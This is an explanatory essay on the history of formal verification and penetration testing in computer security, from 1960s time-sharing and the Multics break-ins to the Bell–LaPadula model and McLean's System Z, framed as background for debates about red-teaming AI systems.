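# Formal proof and adversarial testing in computer security, and what their history implies for AI safety

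## What are the formal and empirical traditions in computer security?

Computer security aims to stop people from reading, changing or blocking access to information without permission. Its practitioners have two ways of judging whether a system is secure. In the formal tradition, researchers define security mathematically and try to prove that a system meets the definition. In the empirical tradition, testers attack the system and its owners fix the flaws that the attacks reveal. Both traditions developed in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, when the military began storing classified information on computers that many people used at once.

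A dispute in AI safety has revived the argument between the formal and empirical traditions. AI companies employ people to attack their systems, provoke harmful behaviour and report what they find so that developers can correct it. Some researchers argue that this work makes AI safer now. Others argue that it cannot do so until somebody has a theory of what makes an AI system safe. Both groups cite the history of computer security as a precedent.

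### Many users, one machine

Until the early 1960s most computers ran one job after another. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the output, and security depended mostly on a locked room. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, called this the "sheltered" approach, which meant keeping strangers away from the computer and shielding it to contain its electromagnetic emissions.

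Time-sharing made computers harder to secure. A time-sharing computer switches among its users' programs so quickly that each user seems to have the machine to himself. By 1963, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at once over telephone lines (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Programmers could correct their errors at a terminal instead of waiting hours for each run. But different users' programs and data were in main memory at the same time, and the users worked out of sight of the operators and each other.

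*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest device for keeping programs apart. A special hardware register holds two numbers, a base and a bound, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. With a base of 4,000 and a bound of 1,000, a program may use memory addresses 4,000 to 4,999. Only the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, may change the register, and a single "privileged" bit marks when the supervisor is running. If a user's program can switch that bit on for itself, or cause the supervisor to load the wrong numbers, the register no longer protects other programs. Everyone's security therefore depends on the supervisor, which in a real time-sharing system was a large and intricate program.

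Universities could tolerate some leakage of information between users. MIT had to stop one program from overwriting another, but MacKenzie and Pottinger found that nobody there worried much about users reading each other's files, whereas the military did. In April 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, led a conference session on the problem. Ware (1967) warned in his own contribution, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, that a shared machine might leak one user's information to another. He listed the places where this could happen: an operator might load a doctored supervisor program, a maintenance engineer might rewire a protective circuit, or an eavesdropper might tap a line or recover text from a printer ribbon.

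Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified communications, spoke next. He said that programs "must be considered to be hostile", as quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger. Some memory protection then on the market did not meet this standard. It stopped a program from writing outside its own area but let it read there, which protected against other users' mistakes but not against spying.

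Soon afterward, a contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy on such sharing. In October 1967 the department set up a task force under Ware. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware report. The task force judged that existing technology could protect classified information if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not if uncleared people at unguarded terminals shared the machine. It also concluded that software safeguards alone would never suffice, and that operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every possible set of conditions.

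### The working vocabulary

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* recounts that the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write software on a machine where analysts would apply it to Top Secret data. The examples below use an imagined version of that machine to illustrate the terms that recur in this history.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the shared machine |
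|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules on who may do what with which information | A programmer with a Secret clearance may not learn the contents of a Top Secret file. |
| Security model | A mathematical definition of what "secure" means for a class of systems | In every state the machine can reach, no user has read access to a file classified above that user's clearance. |
| Specification | The exact statement of what a system must and must not do, against which someone attempts a proof | If a file's classification exceeds the user's clearance, the routine that opens files returns an error and nothing else. |
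| Threat model | A statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what the defenders must protect | The attacker is a programmer who can run any software but cannot touch the hardware, and who wants the Top Secret files. |
| Assurance | The grounds for believing that a system enforces its policy, as distinct from the features it has | File labels are a feature. A line-by-line review of the code that checks them gives assurance. |
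| Formal verification | A mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a design or program satisfies its specification | A proof shows that the routine returns the error for every forbidden pairing of user and file. |
| Penetration test | An authorised attempt to break into a system in order to find its flaws | The centre gives an expert an ordinary account and asks him to read a Top Secret file. |
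| Red team | A group that plays a realistic adversary against a system or organisation; in the 1970s, a "tiger team" | A group imitates a foreign intelligence service and may deceive the operators as well as attack the software. |

People can make mistakes when they turn a security policy into a model, the model into a specification, or the specification into a program. Formal verification shows that the program meets the specification. People still have to judge whether the specification expresses what the people who wrote the policy wanted.

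### What each side counts as evidence

In June 1965 the System Development Corporation (SDC), a RAND offshoot that ran an early time-sharing system, invited security officials to a seminar. *Security in the Computer Environment* (Dennis, 1966) records the proceedings. Donald Drukey, an SDC manager, asked the officials what it would take for them to "grant a clearance to a computer". He wanted to know how much evidence and how many checks they needed, and whether it would be enough for a system to report tampering or they had to know that nobody could get past its protections. The formal and empirical traditions answer these questions about assurance differently.

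To claim that a system is secure is to claim that it behaves properly for every sequence of actions open to an attacker. A penetration test tries only some of those sequences. One successful attack disproves the claim, but if every attack fails, the tester can still only guess about the sequences that weren't tried. Trying them all is rarely possible. Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of four-letter passwords, of which there are 456,976. A computer that tries a million a second can get through them in under half a second. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, which would take more than 580,000 years to test at the same rate, and an operating system depends on far more than two numbers.

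A proof covers all cases at once because it reasons from the program's structure rather than from samples of its behaviour. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the contrast between proof and testing as one between deductive and inductive knowledge. Peters wanted a deductive result, with the critical parts of a supervisor certified as free of error for all possible inputs and timings. In 1967, however, he still expected confidence to come inductively, from keeping those parts few and testing them well.

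A proof shows that a program meets its specification in every case, provided that certain assumptions hold. If the specification forbids only reading above one's clearance, a program run by a Top Secret user could satisfy it while copying a Top Secret file into an unclassified one for anybody to read. A proof about software also doesn't cover the rewired circuit or the printer ribbon on Ware's list. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", hard to establish because one must show that one has anticipated every threat. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could create false confidence in the system as a whole. A tester has an advantage here because he works on the actual machine, with its wiring and staff, and can stumble on a weakness that nobody thought to model.

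Robert von Buelow, who ran a development group at SDC, told the 1965 seminar that his staff had added memory protection to their computer, the Q-32, and then asked one of their own experts to find ways around it. The expert found more than a dozen. The staff closed some with new hardware and others with software changes, and von Buelow reported that, as far as they knew, nobody was now violating the protection. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls joining SDC as a trainee that summer and writing, with some colleagues, a small program that took over the Q-32's operating system and rearranged other users' stored programs to make room for their own. Other users altered the scheduler to get more than their share of computing time. Schaefer recalls no protected memory on the Q-32 at all, so the two accounts do not fully agree. But von Buelow spoke only of the violations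 he had heard about, and users who had found an undetected way around the protection had little reason to report it.

### The order of events

Attacks on computer systems began too early to fit a common account of the field, in which researchers first tried to prove systems secure, found this impractical and settled for attacking them. By Schaefer's account, Earl Boebert exploited a flaw in a computer at Stanford University in the early 1960s to read and alter its memory. The SDC expert had done his work by June 1965, and RAND had carried out penetration studies for the government before the conference of 1967. The introduction to *Computer Security, Part 2*, a journal issue on the field's past, says historians concentrate on that conference session and the Ware report, which may be why the common account omits the earlier attacks.

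In 1967 Weissman asked Schaefer for a formal statement of the access rules in ADEPT-50, a new SDC operating system for classified work. The statement was a security model, but nobody had proved that the program obeyed it. Academic computer scientists who were worried about unreliable software in general developed the techniques for such proofs. Military sponsors adopted them after tiger teams had broken into one system after another. Slayton (2021) writes in *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* that the teams of the late 1960s and early 1970s always succeeded. In 1972 an Air Force panel concluded from these break-ins that patching was probably futile and called for systems that experts could analyse completely.

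The formal programme began as a reaction to attacks, but it never replaced testing by attack. The Ware task force had already asked for periodic penetration tests, including some by outsiders, and tiger teams kept trying to break into systems through the 1970s while other researchers tried to prove systems secure. Slayton judges that the attempts at proof produced no provably secure computer, though they did create a community of experts. In 1983 the government issued the Orange Book, criteria for grading the security of commercial products, but later largely abandoned it. Testing became central again in the 1990s, when penetration testers and real intruders broke into military networks and gave advocates of better defences their most persuasive evidence.

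### Three meanings of "prior theory"

Whether testers need a theory before they start depends on what "theory" means, and people who argue about this often use the word differently.

It can mean a definition of failure. To count his dozen successes, von Buelow's expert had to know that leaving one's assigned area of memory was a violation. Every attacker needs at least this much, though the definition need not be mathematical and can change with the owner's purposes. SDC's engineers had wanted to stop programs from "clobbering one another", while Peters also considered the system broken if a program silently read another program's data. A tester with only the engineers' purpose in mind might have approved a machine that the NSA would reject.

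The word can also mean a general design principle. Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight, including least privilege (give each program and user only the access the job requires), fail-safe defaults (refuse access unless a rule permits it) and complete mediation (check every access to every object). They drew the principles from experience and recommended them because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They thought the principles served best as warnings that a design needed another look, since following them tends to make flaws fewer and less serious but guarantees nothing. Testers can begin without any such principles, and these eight were themselves based partly on a series of penetration exercises that had all succeeded.

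The most demanding meaning is a proof that a particular program, on particular hardware, satisfies a particular specification. Such a proof requires a mathematically exact definition of failure, and changing the program can invalidate the proof. The SDC expert had no such proof in 1965. His employers still closed the holes he found, but he could not give them a reason to believe that he had found them all.

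## Why did the first penetration testers ask for proof?

Some of the people who called for provably secure computers in the early 1970s had been breaking into the existing ones. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, had to find a way for people with different clearances to share a computer. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he thought the Ware report had described the problems but offered almost no solutions, so in February 1972 he commissioned a new panel of experts from industry, universities and the NSA. The consultant James Anderson set out the panel's findings that October in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972).

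The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. The Air Force avoided this threat by clearing every user for the most secret file on a machine and running separate computers for other work. The panel estimated that these measures wasted about $100 million a year.

### Penetrate and patch

Security specialists came to use "penetrate and patch" to mean finding flaws by attack and repairing them one at a time. The panel thought that this would never produce a machine that was secure against malicious users. Every known tiger team had succeeded so far, even against systems whose owners had tested them carefully. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, hoped to use a system named DIAOLS for several levels of classified data, and tested it extensively before letting outside teams attack it in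 July 1971. Tom Van Vleck, a former Multics developer, recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation* that by the end of the trial in August 1972, the attackers could control the system from a distant terminal.

Repairs made little difference. After a tiger team had broken into one large system, its user and its manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system. The repairs and the tests that followed took 10 to 15 man-years of work. A second exercise broke into the repaired system in less than one man-week. The panel turned such experience into rough prices:

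| What the Air Force does | Cost to the Air Force | Cost to an attacker of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns the system from scratch | $10 million | "Blocked" |

By these estimates, spending half a million dollars on patches raised an attacker's costs by $5,000. The last row was a forecast, since nobody had yet built such a system.

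A tiger team's failure to break in gave the system's owner little assurance. The result depended on who was on the team, and Schell thought that a system might survive only because its attackers lacked skill or imagination. The panel went a little too far in concluding that the security of the system was simply unknown after a failed attack. The owner did learn that people of a certain skill, with a certain amount of time, had not gotten in, and the panel's own table ranks systems by the effort needed to break them. But the owner had no reason to expect that a better team would fail too.

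The panel traced the trouble to the lack of a security model. Designers had added protective measures piecemeal and meant them to contain accidents. Without an exact statement of what the system had to prevent, nobody could say which parts needed a check or when the repairs were finished.

### The reference monitor

The panel proposed to concentrate security in one mechanism that people could examine completely. Schell had already come up with the idea and called it a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the reference monitor checks a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write" where they meet. The security kernel is the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor.

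A reference monitor must have three properties:

- **It is tamper-proof.** A user who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything.
- **It checks every access.** A program that can go around the monitor can break the rules, so people must trust and examine that program as well.
- **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

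The panel used these properties to explain why tiger teams kept defeating GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. If the supervisor was treated as doing the checking itself, the reference monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large for anyone to analyse. A demonstration kernel that the Air Force later commissioned had about 1,000 instructions.

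The kernel's small size was meant to make proof possible. The panel wanted a mathematical model of the access rules (the Bell–LaPadula model soon became the standard one), a proof that the model was secure, and a demonstration at every stage of design that the system still matched the model. Schell argued that an evaluator would then only have to verify that the kernel implemented the model correctly, instead of thinking through a nearly endless number of possible attacks.

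The panel expected measures other than a reference monitor to identify users, protect the building and the communication lines, and cope with faulty hardware.

### Breaking into Multics

The panel thought Multics was the best existing base for a reference monitor. MIT had begun designing this time-sharing system in 1965 with security as a main goal, and Honeywell now sold it. Multics divided memory into segments, and the hardware was supposed to check the user's rights each time a program referred to one. Eight "rings" of privilege separated the supervisor, in ring 0, from users' programs in the outer rings. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted to use Multics for both Secret and Top Secret work.

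Schell and Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant, led the attempt to break Multics. Their 2002 paper, *Thirty Years Later*, reprints their 1974 evaluation and describes how it came about. The Air Force had proposed a project to improve the security of Multics, but Honeywell had declined because it considered the system secure enough. The Air Force then wanted evidence that it wasn't, so the evaluators had a motive to find flaws. They also had to decide whether a reference monitor was practical for Multics and which improvements would make the system safe enough in the meantime.

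They set out to find one flaw in each of three areas: the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They rehearsed their attacks on a Multics system at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, and then carried them out on the Multics system at MIT, trying to avoid detection as a real spy would.

To test the hardware, they wrote a program that checked a protective feature about once a minute. It ran for 1,100 hours without detecting a failed component. While experimenting with it, however, they noticed that one unusual sequence of instructions made the processor skip the check that the design required on every access. Honeywell indicated that engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then made the same modification at every other site.

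The team found a software flaw in how the supervisor checked addresses. When a user's program asked the supervisor to store a result, the program supplied the address, and the supervisor checked that the user had permission to write there. The team supplied an address that moved forward each time the machine used it, so the supervisor checked a harmless location and then wrote to a forbidden one.

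Another software flaw came from an unfinished repair. Much of the supervisor relied on users being unable to change a certain hardware register. The developers unlocked the register to help people writing programming languages, then started to look for code that this made unsafe. Karger and Schell guessed that the search had missed something, and they soon found a routine that let them write into protected memory.

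Once the team could do that, the operating procedures gave little protection. They could alter the system's record of who they were, pose as an administrator, copy the password file and reset the dates that staff checked for signs of tampering. Van Vleck, who had written the code that stored the passwords in scrambled form, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting at Honeywell.

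The team estimated, on the high side, that the attacks took 257 man-hours, or about six weeks' work for one person, and $1,560 of computer time. Those figures exclude writing the hardware test program and unscrambling the passwords. Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, and they had the source code and a second machine for practice. But any user at MIT could read the source code, they broke in without privileged accounts, and a foreign intelligence service could have devoted far more time and money to an attack. The designers of Multics had never promised to keep such a service out. Van Vleck quotes a 1965 design paper which stated that the system "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage".

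Karger and Schell still judged Multics significantly better than its competitors. They thought an improved version could serve users who all had at least a Secret clearance, but that Multics would need a security kernel before uncleared people could share it. Honeywell's next Multics computer, the 6180, moved the rings into hardware, which blocked the software attacks that had worked on the old machine. The team examined the 6180 briefly and found more flaws. They took less than five man-hours to find, confirm and exploit one of them, and in September 1973 they used it to print an illicit message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

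Van Vleck writes that the developers had expected good architecture and careful coding to be enough, but after the break-ins they saw a need for both a convincing proof and comprehensive testing. But ring 0 alone had about 44,000 lines of code, and so much of it was unrelated to security that verifying the security-related code wasn't feasible.

### A flaw that only its maker can find

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether an enemy could plant a trap door, which is hidden code that gives access to anyone who knows how to trigger it. Posing as staff who maintained the Multics program library, they inserted one in the compiled version of a supervisor routine and reset the file's dates. The next copy of the system that MIT generated included the trap door.

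Whenever a program called the altered routine, the hidden code compared 72 bits from the caller with a secret key. If the bits matched, the caller could read or change any word in the supervisor's memory. Otherwise the routine returned its normal answer. A tester who did not know the key would therefore have seen correct behaviour in every trial. There are 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible keys, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 150 million years.

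Reading the source code would not have helped either, because the change was only in the compiled version. Recompiling the routine would have removed it. But Karger and Schell pointed out that an enemy could alter the compiler so that it put the trap door back, even after someone had recompiled the compiler itself.

The team told Honeywell about its results in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine so that other sites would not receive the trap door. The team then made a harmless change to a different routine in the 6180's software to find out whether a manufacturer would unknowingly distribute a trap door. Altering one more instruction would have turned the change into a working trap door. Honeywell shipped the change to its customers, and the team confirmed that it had reached the computer in the Pentagon.

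They hinted at the change in their June 1974 report, but nobody found it for about another year. By Karger and Schell's account, it was found during a security audit at General Motors, when the routine returned an odd error. Harry Quackenboss, who worked on that system, remembers Multics developers phoning to ask him to try a command. He recalls on the history site Multicians that the altered routine reported a change of ring it had not made. Van Vleck maintains that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180, which can be true only if harmless back doors like this one are excluded.

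The discovery is weak evidence that an audit would catch a real trap door, since an enemy would have made the odd behaviour appear only when someone supplied a key. Karger and Schell called testing "utterly useless" against that kind of malicious code, but they did not dismiss testing in general. By 2002 one of them was working for an IBM group that broke into systems with the owners' permission.

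Proof alone would not have stopped the trap door either, because a proof about the source code does not cover a change to the compiled program. The Anderson panel therefore wanted people with clearances to write the kernel in a guarded environment, and wanted somebody to certify the compiler or check its output independently. These precautions are much easier to take for a small kernel than for a whole operating system.

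### The arithmetic of attacker and defender

Even without planted flaws, an attacker has a statistical advantage over a defender who patches. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the defender has found and fixed 900. An attacker working independently finds 20 of the original 1,000. There is a 90% chance that the defender has fixed any one of these, and about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the defender has fixed all 20. The attacker therefore has about an 88% chance of holding at least one flaw that still works.

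The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a larger example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug in that time. Brian, who defends the computer, has 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in the first year, and that there would be a 10% chance that Paddy's was among them.

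Anderson's assumptions actually give Brian about 10,000 bugs a year and a 1% chance of finding any particular one, because 10 million hours is a hundredth of a billion. Brian would need 100 million hours a year to reach the printed figures. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because Brian would need about 230 years to have a 90% chance of finding any particular bug, even though he does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy.

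Both examples assume that the two sides search independently, that all flaws are equally easy to find, that repairs create no new flaws and that one flaw is enough for a break-in. The results change a great deal with the number of flaws and the way the two sides find them:

| Situation | Chance that the attacker finds no working flaw |
|---|---|
| 1,000 flaws, 900 fixed; the attacker finds 20 | 12% |
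| 1,000 flaws, 990 fixed; the attacker finds 20 | 82% |
| 10 flaws, 9 fixed; the attacker has a 1-in-50 chance of finding each | 98% |
| 10 classes of 100 flaws, 9 classes fixed; the attacker's 20 all belong to one class, chosen at random | 90% |
| 900 easy flaws, all fixed, and 100 hard ones, none fixed; anyone is ten times as likely to find a given easy flaw as a given hard one | 80% |
| 900 flaws fixed and 100 not; the attacker is ten times as likely to find a given unfixed flaw as a given fixed one | Almost 0% |

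When flaws are few, the defender can realistically hope to find them all. Suppose that one round of testing catches each flaw with a probability of 90%, and that a second round does equally well on whatever is left. Two rounds will clear a system of ten flaws about 90% of the time, but a system of 1,000 flaws only about once in 23,000 attempts. This is a statistical argument for a small kernel, and it holds even if nobody proves anything about the kernel. Ross Anderson accepted the argument but doubted that vendors would adopt small kernels soon, because small kernels would make application developers' work harder.

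Clustering helps a defender who can repair a whole class of flaws at once. If 1,000 flaws fall into ten equal classes, someone who finds 40 at random has an 86% chance of finding at least one from every class. Real flaws do cluster, as MIT researchers found in 1973 when they searched the Multics supervisor for other places where a user could change a value after the supervisor checked it but before the supervisor used it. Van Vleck reports that they found at least eight exploitable flaws and fixed them all the same way, by having the supervisor make its own copy of the value first. The National Bureau of Standards complained in 1976 that the same flaw kept reappearing in different systems. But the new flaws in the 6180 show that a defender can close several classes and still miss others.

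Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. Karger and Schell needed about 60 man-hours to identify the hardware flaw in Multics and half an hour for each of two software flaws. If the attacker and defender both tend to find the easy flaws, patching works better than the 12% figure suggests. For example, MIT independently repaired the flaw in the supervisor's address check in February 1973, the same month the Air Force team identified it. Patching works worse if the attacker has methods the defender lacks. A keyed trap door is the extreme case, because the attacker already knows where it is and the defender has almost no chance of finding it by testing.

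The assumption that one flaw is enough for an attacker also matters. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must be perfect, because it implies that any imperfect defence is worthless. A defender can also watch for intruders and limit what they gain from one break-in. Multics kept records that might have exposed an intruder, but a single software flaw gave Karger and Schell enough control to falsify them.

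## What did the formal programme set out to prove, and how far did it get?

The researchers who took up the Anderson panel's plan wanted to prove that a computer would never pass information to someone without the clearance for it, whatever programs its users ran. By 1973 they had a mathematical definition of "secure", though critics later found serious gaps in it. They proved properties of several designs but completed very few proofs about finished programs.

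The Air Force paid David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of Mitre, a research corporation that grew out of an MIT laboratory, to work on the definition. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), they took their basic concepts from general systems theory and tried to give precise meanings to "security" and "compromise". They revised their model over the next three years. According to the introduction to their 1976 summary (in IEEE's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*), engineers from the Air Force, Mitre and Honeywell were by then using the model to design a security kernel for Multics.

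### The Bell–LaPadula model

The model describes a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next. Its subjects are users and the programs running on their behalf. Its objects are things that hold information, such as files. Every subject and object has a security level, which combines a classification (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) with a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. One level "dominates" another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Some pairs of levels have no order. For example, neither Top Secret without the nuclear category nor Secret with it dominates the other.

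A state records which objects each subject has open and in what way, what the access matrix permits, and the level of every subject and object. It is secure if every open access obeys three rules:

- **Simple security, or "no read up".** A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's level.
- **The \*-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down".** A subject may add to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's current level.
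- **Discretionary security.** The access matrix must also permit the access.

A subject's current level is the level at which it is working, and it cannot exceed the subject's clearance. Bell (1974) added the current level in *Secure Computer Systems* partly to save time, because the kernel could then compare a requested file with one level instead of with every file the subject already had open.

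Offices that handled paper documents had no explicit rule against writing down to a lower classification level, because officials trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into public documents. But on a computer, a trustworthy person may run a program that somebody else wrote. Daniel Edwards, the NSA's representative on the Anderson panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its advertised job while secretly breaking the security rules. Because nobody could inspect every program for hidden code, Bell and LaPadula wanted rules that would stop a Trojan horse from leaking information even while it ran.

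Suppose an uncleared spy writes a useful text editor, and an analyst with a Secret clearance starts using it. The spy also creates an Unclassified file called "notes" and gives everyone permission to add to it. The analyst sets her current level to Secret and opens a Secret file called "plans".

1. The editor asks to read "plans". The analyst's level dominates the file's level and the matrix lists her as a reader, so the kernel grants the request and records the access.
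2. The hidden code asks to add text to "notes". The matrix permits this, because the spy arranged it. But Unclassified does not dominate Secret, so the kernel refuses and the state stays as it was.

Requesting "notes" first would not help the hidden code, because the analyst's current level is already Secret. If she had started work at the Unclassified level, the editor could have written to "notes" but could not have read "plans". A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still covers a refusal of this kind.

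The rules protect only confidentiality. The same Trojan horse could fill the analyst's Secret files with nonsense or add nonsense to a Top Secret file it cannot read.

### The Basic Security Theorem

Bell and LaPadula's main result, the Basic Security Theorem, is that a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and every change of state it can make meets two conditions. Any access that the change adds must obey the three rules, and the change must remove any existing access that would break them under the new levels or permissions.

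The proof is by induction. The first state is secure by assumption. Suppose the nth state is secure. Every open access in the next state is either new, and covered by the first condition, or left over from the nth, and covered by the second. The next state is therefore secure, and by the same argument so is every state after it. Conversely, a change that failed either condition would produce a state containing a forbidden access.

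Engineers can therefore check each kind of change once instead of checking every sequence of changes. *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* (Perrine, 2002) describes a kernel with 32 calls, the requests that other programs could make of it. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of ten calls, even ignoring the data passed with them. The KSOS designers planned to define one secure starting state and show that each of the 32 calls led from a secure state to another secure state.

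Schell applied this kind of reasoning in 1979, when he told Air Force readers that a kernel that precisely followed the model would resist "all those clever attacks that the kernel designers never contemplated" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger). This is true of attacks that consist of forbidden reads and writes, but engineers who tried to build such kernels also had to deal with legitimate programs that broke the rules and with leaks that the rules did not forbid.

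### Programs that have to write down

A print spooler collects users' documents and queues them for the printers. If one spooler serves printers at every classification, it must be able to read Top Secret documents, so it runs at the Top Secret level. But whenever it queues an Unclassified document for an Unclassified printer, it writes to a lower level, which the \*-property forbids.

Mitre's engineers discovered the general problem when they applied the model to their small demonstration kernel. They solved it by exempting certain "trusted subjects" from the \*-property. Bell insisted on exempting a program only if someone had shown that it would not leak information in the way the rule was meant to prevent.

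The exemptions meant that more code had to be proved secure. Spoolers, backup programs and network interfaces all needed them, and a Trojan horse might exploit any of these programs to leak information. Engineers began to use the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. In SCOMP, a secure computer that Honeywell developed from the mid-1970s, about 10,000 lines of trusted software sat outside a kernel of roughly the same size, so verifying only the kernel would have left about half of the critical code unverified.

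### Signalling with a file lock

A covert channel passes information through a mechanism not meant to carry it. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term in 1973, in a paper about customers who wanted to be sure a computer service could not leak their data. People who worked on military systems already knew of the problem.

One covert channel uses the lock that stops a person from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. Suppose that a Trojan horse with access to Top Secret files has an uncleared accomplice, and that both can open the same Unclassified file, though the Trojan horse may only read it. The two share a schedule of ten turns a second. To send a 1, the Trojan horse opens the file for reading, and to send a 0 it leaves the file alone. On each turn the accomplice tries to write to the file. If the lock blocks the write, the accomplice records a 1, and if the write succeeds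 it records a 0. At ten bits a second, a page of 2,000 characters would take about 27 minutes to send.

Neither program has broken a rule. The Trojan horse has only read an Unclassified file, and the accomplice has only tried to write to a file at its own level. The model allows the leak because it does not count the lock as an object. If the designers did count it, setting the lock would be writing to a lower level, and the kernel would have to stop Top Secret programs from locking the Unclassified files they read.

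Programs can also signal through timing. A Trojan horse might keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and a second program working with it could read the message from the clock when it got its turn. Other users' activity makes this signal noisy, but the receiving program can correct for that given enough time.

Designers could close some of these channels by giving each level what looked like its own copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the computer badly for legitimate users. The team that built a security kernel for IBM's System/370 concluded that it could only reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths". The panel had wanted a design that blocked malicious users completely, so it was a large concession for engineers to accept some rate of leakage.

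### What the undecidability result rules out

In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman published a theorem that seems to make the formal programme impossible. They wrote that there was "no hope of finding an algorithm" that could certify the safety of an arbitrary configuration of an arbitrary protection system.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems whose commands can create new subjects and objects and pass access rights between them. They asked whether any sequence of commands could give a subject a right it was not supposed to have. They showed that an access matrix, which records each subject's rights to each object, can store the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that the commands can imitate the machine's steps. The commands can be written so that the forbidden right appears exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing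 had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it will halt, so no algorithm can answer the question about access rights for every system.

The theorem rules out a program that can check every system, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe, just as they can prove that a particular program halts despite Turing's result. If a system cannot create new subjects or objects, it has only a finite number of possible matrices, and a computer could in principle check them all. Bell and LaPadula's approach avoids the general question. Its no-read-up rule applies whatever rights users give one another, so engineers can prove that each kernel call preserves the rule without predicting where those rights will end up.

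The theorem concerns the spread of access rights, although MacKenzie and Pottinger present it as an answer to Lampson's problem of confining information. The difficulty it identifies would remain in a system with no covert channels.

### System Z

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory thought that people were reading too much into the Basic Security Theorem. His 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* reversed the \*-property, so that subjects could write to levels below their own but not above. Marvin Schaefer had suggested the reversed rule and challenged McLean to prove the theorem for it, which he did easily. The induction works for any property that one can check state by state, including one that lets users copy secrets into public files. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that Bell and LaPadula had chosen the right property.

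In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) then found a problem with the original property. He imagined a computer, System Z, that starts in a secure state and has one rule. Whenever a subject asks for any kind of access to any object, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access.

Suppose an uncleared user asks System Z for a Top Secret file. After the change, the user and the file are both Unclassified, so each one's level dominates the other's, and the matrix contains the permission. The new state obeys all three rules, as does every later state. System Z is therefore secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, although anybody can read anything on it.

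McLean concluded that a workable definition of security had to restrict the changes between states as well as the states themselves. Some of the model's defenders answered that it implicitly included a principle of "tranquillity", under which security levels did not change. McLean pointed out that the 1976 version did not mention tranquillity, and that one of the model's rules for Multics violated it.

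Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, agreed that System Z met the definition but denied that this was a defect. He compared his model to Newton's theory of gravity, a simplification that helps people analyse certain questions and leaves others out. He and LaPadula had never claimed to capture everything people mean by security. Anyone who disliked System Z's rule could add tranquillity, which had been in the first report of 1973. Tranquillity either forbids any change to levels (the strong version) or allows changes only when an authorised subject explicitly asks for them (the weak version). Both versions exclude System Z, where a request to read one file changes the level of everything.

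Bell also argued that some customers would want a rule like System Z's. He described a portable computer for soldiers who watch the enemy from forward positions. If they are about to be captured, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as Unclassified. He wrote that real military systems had such functions.

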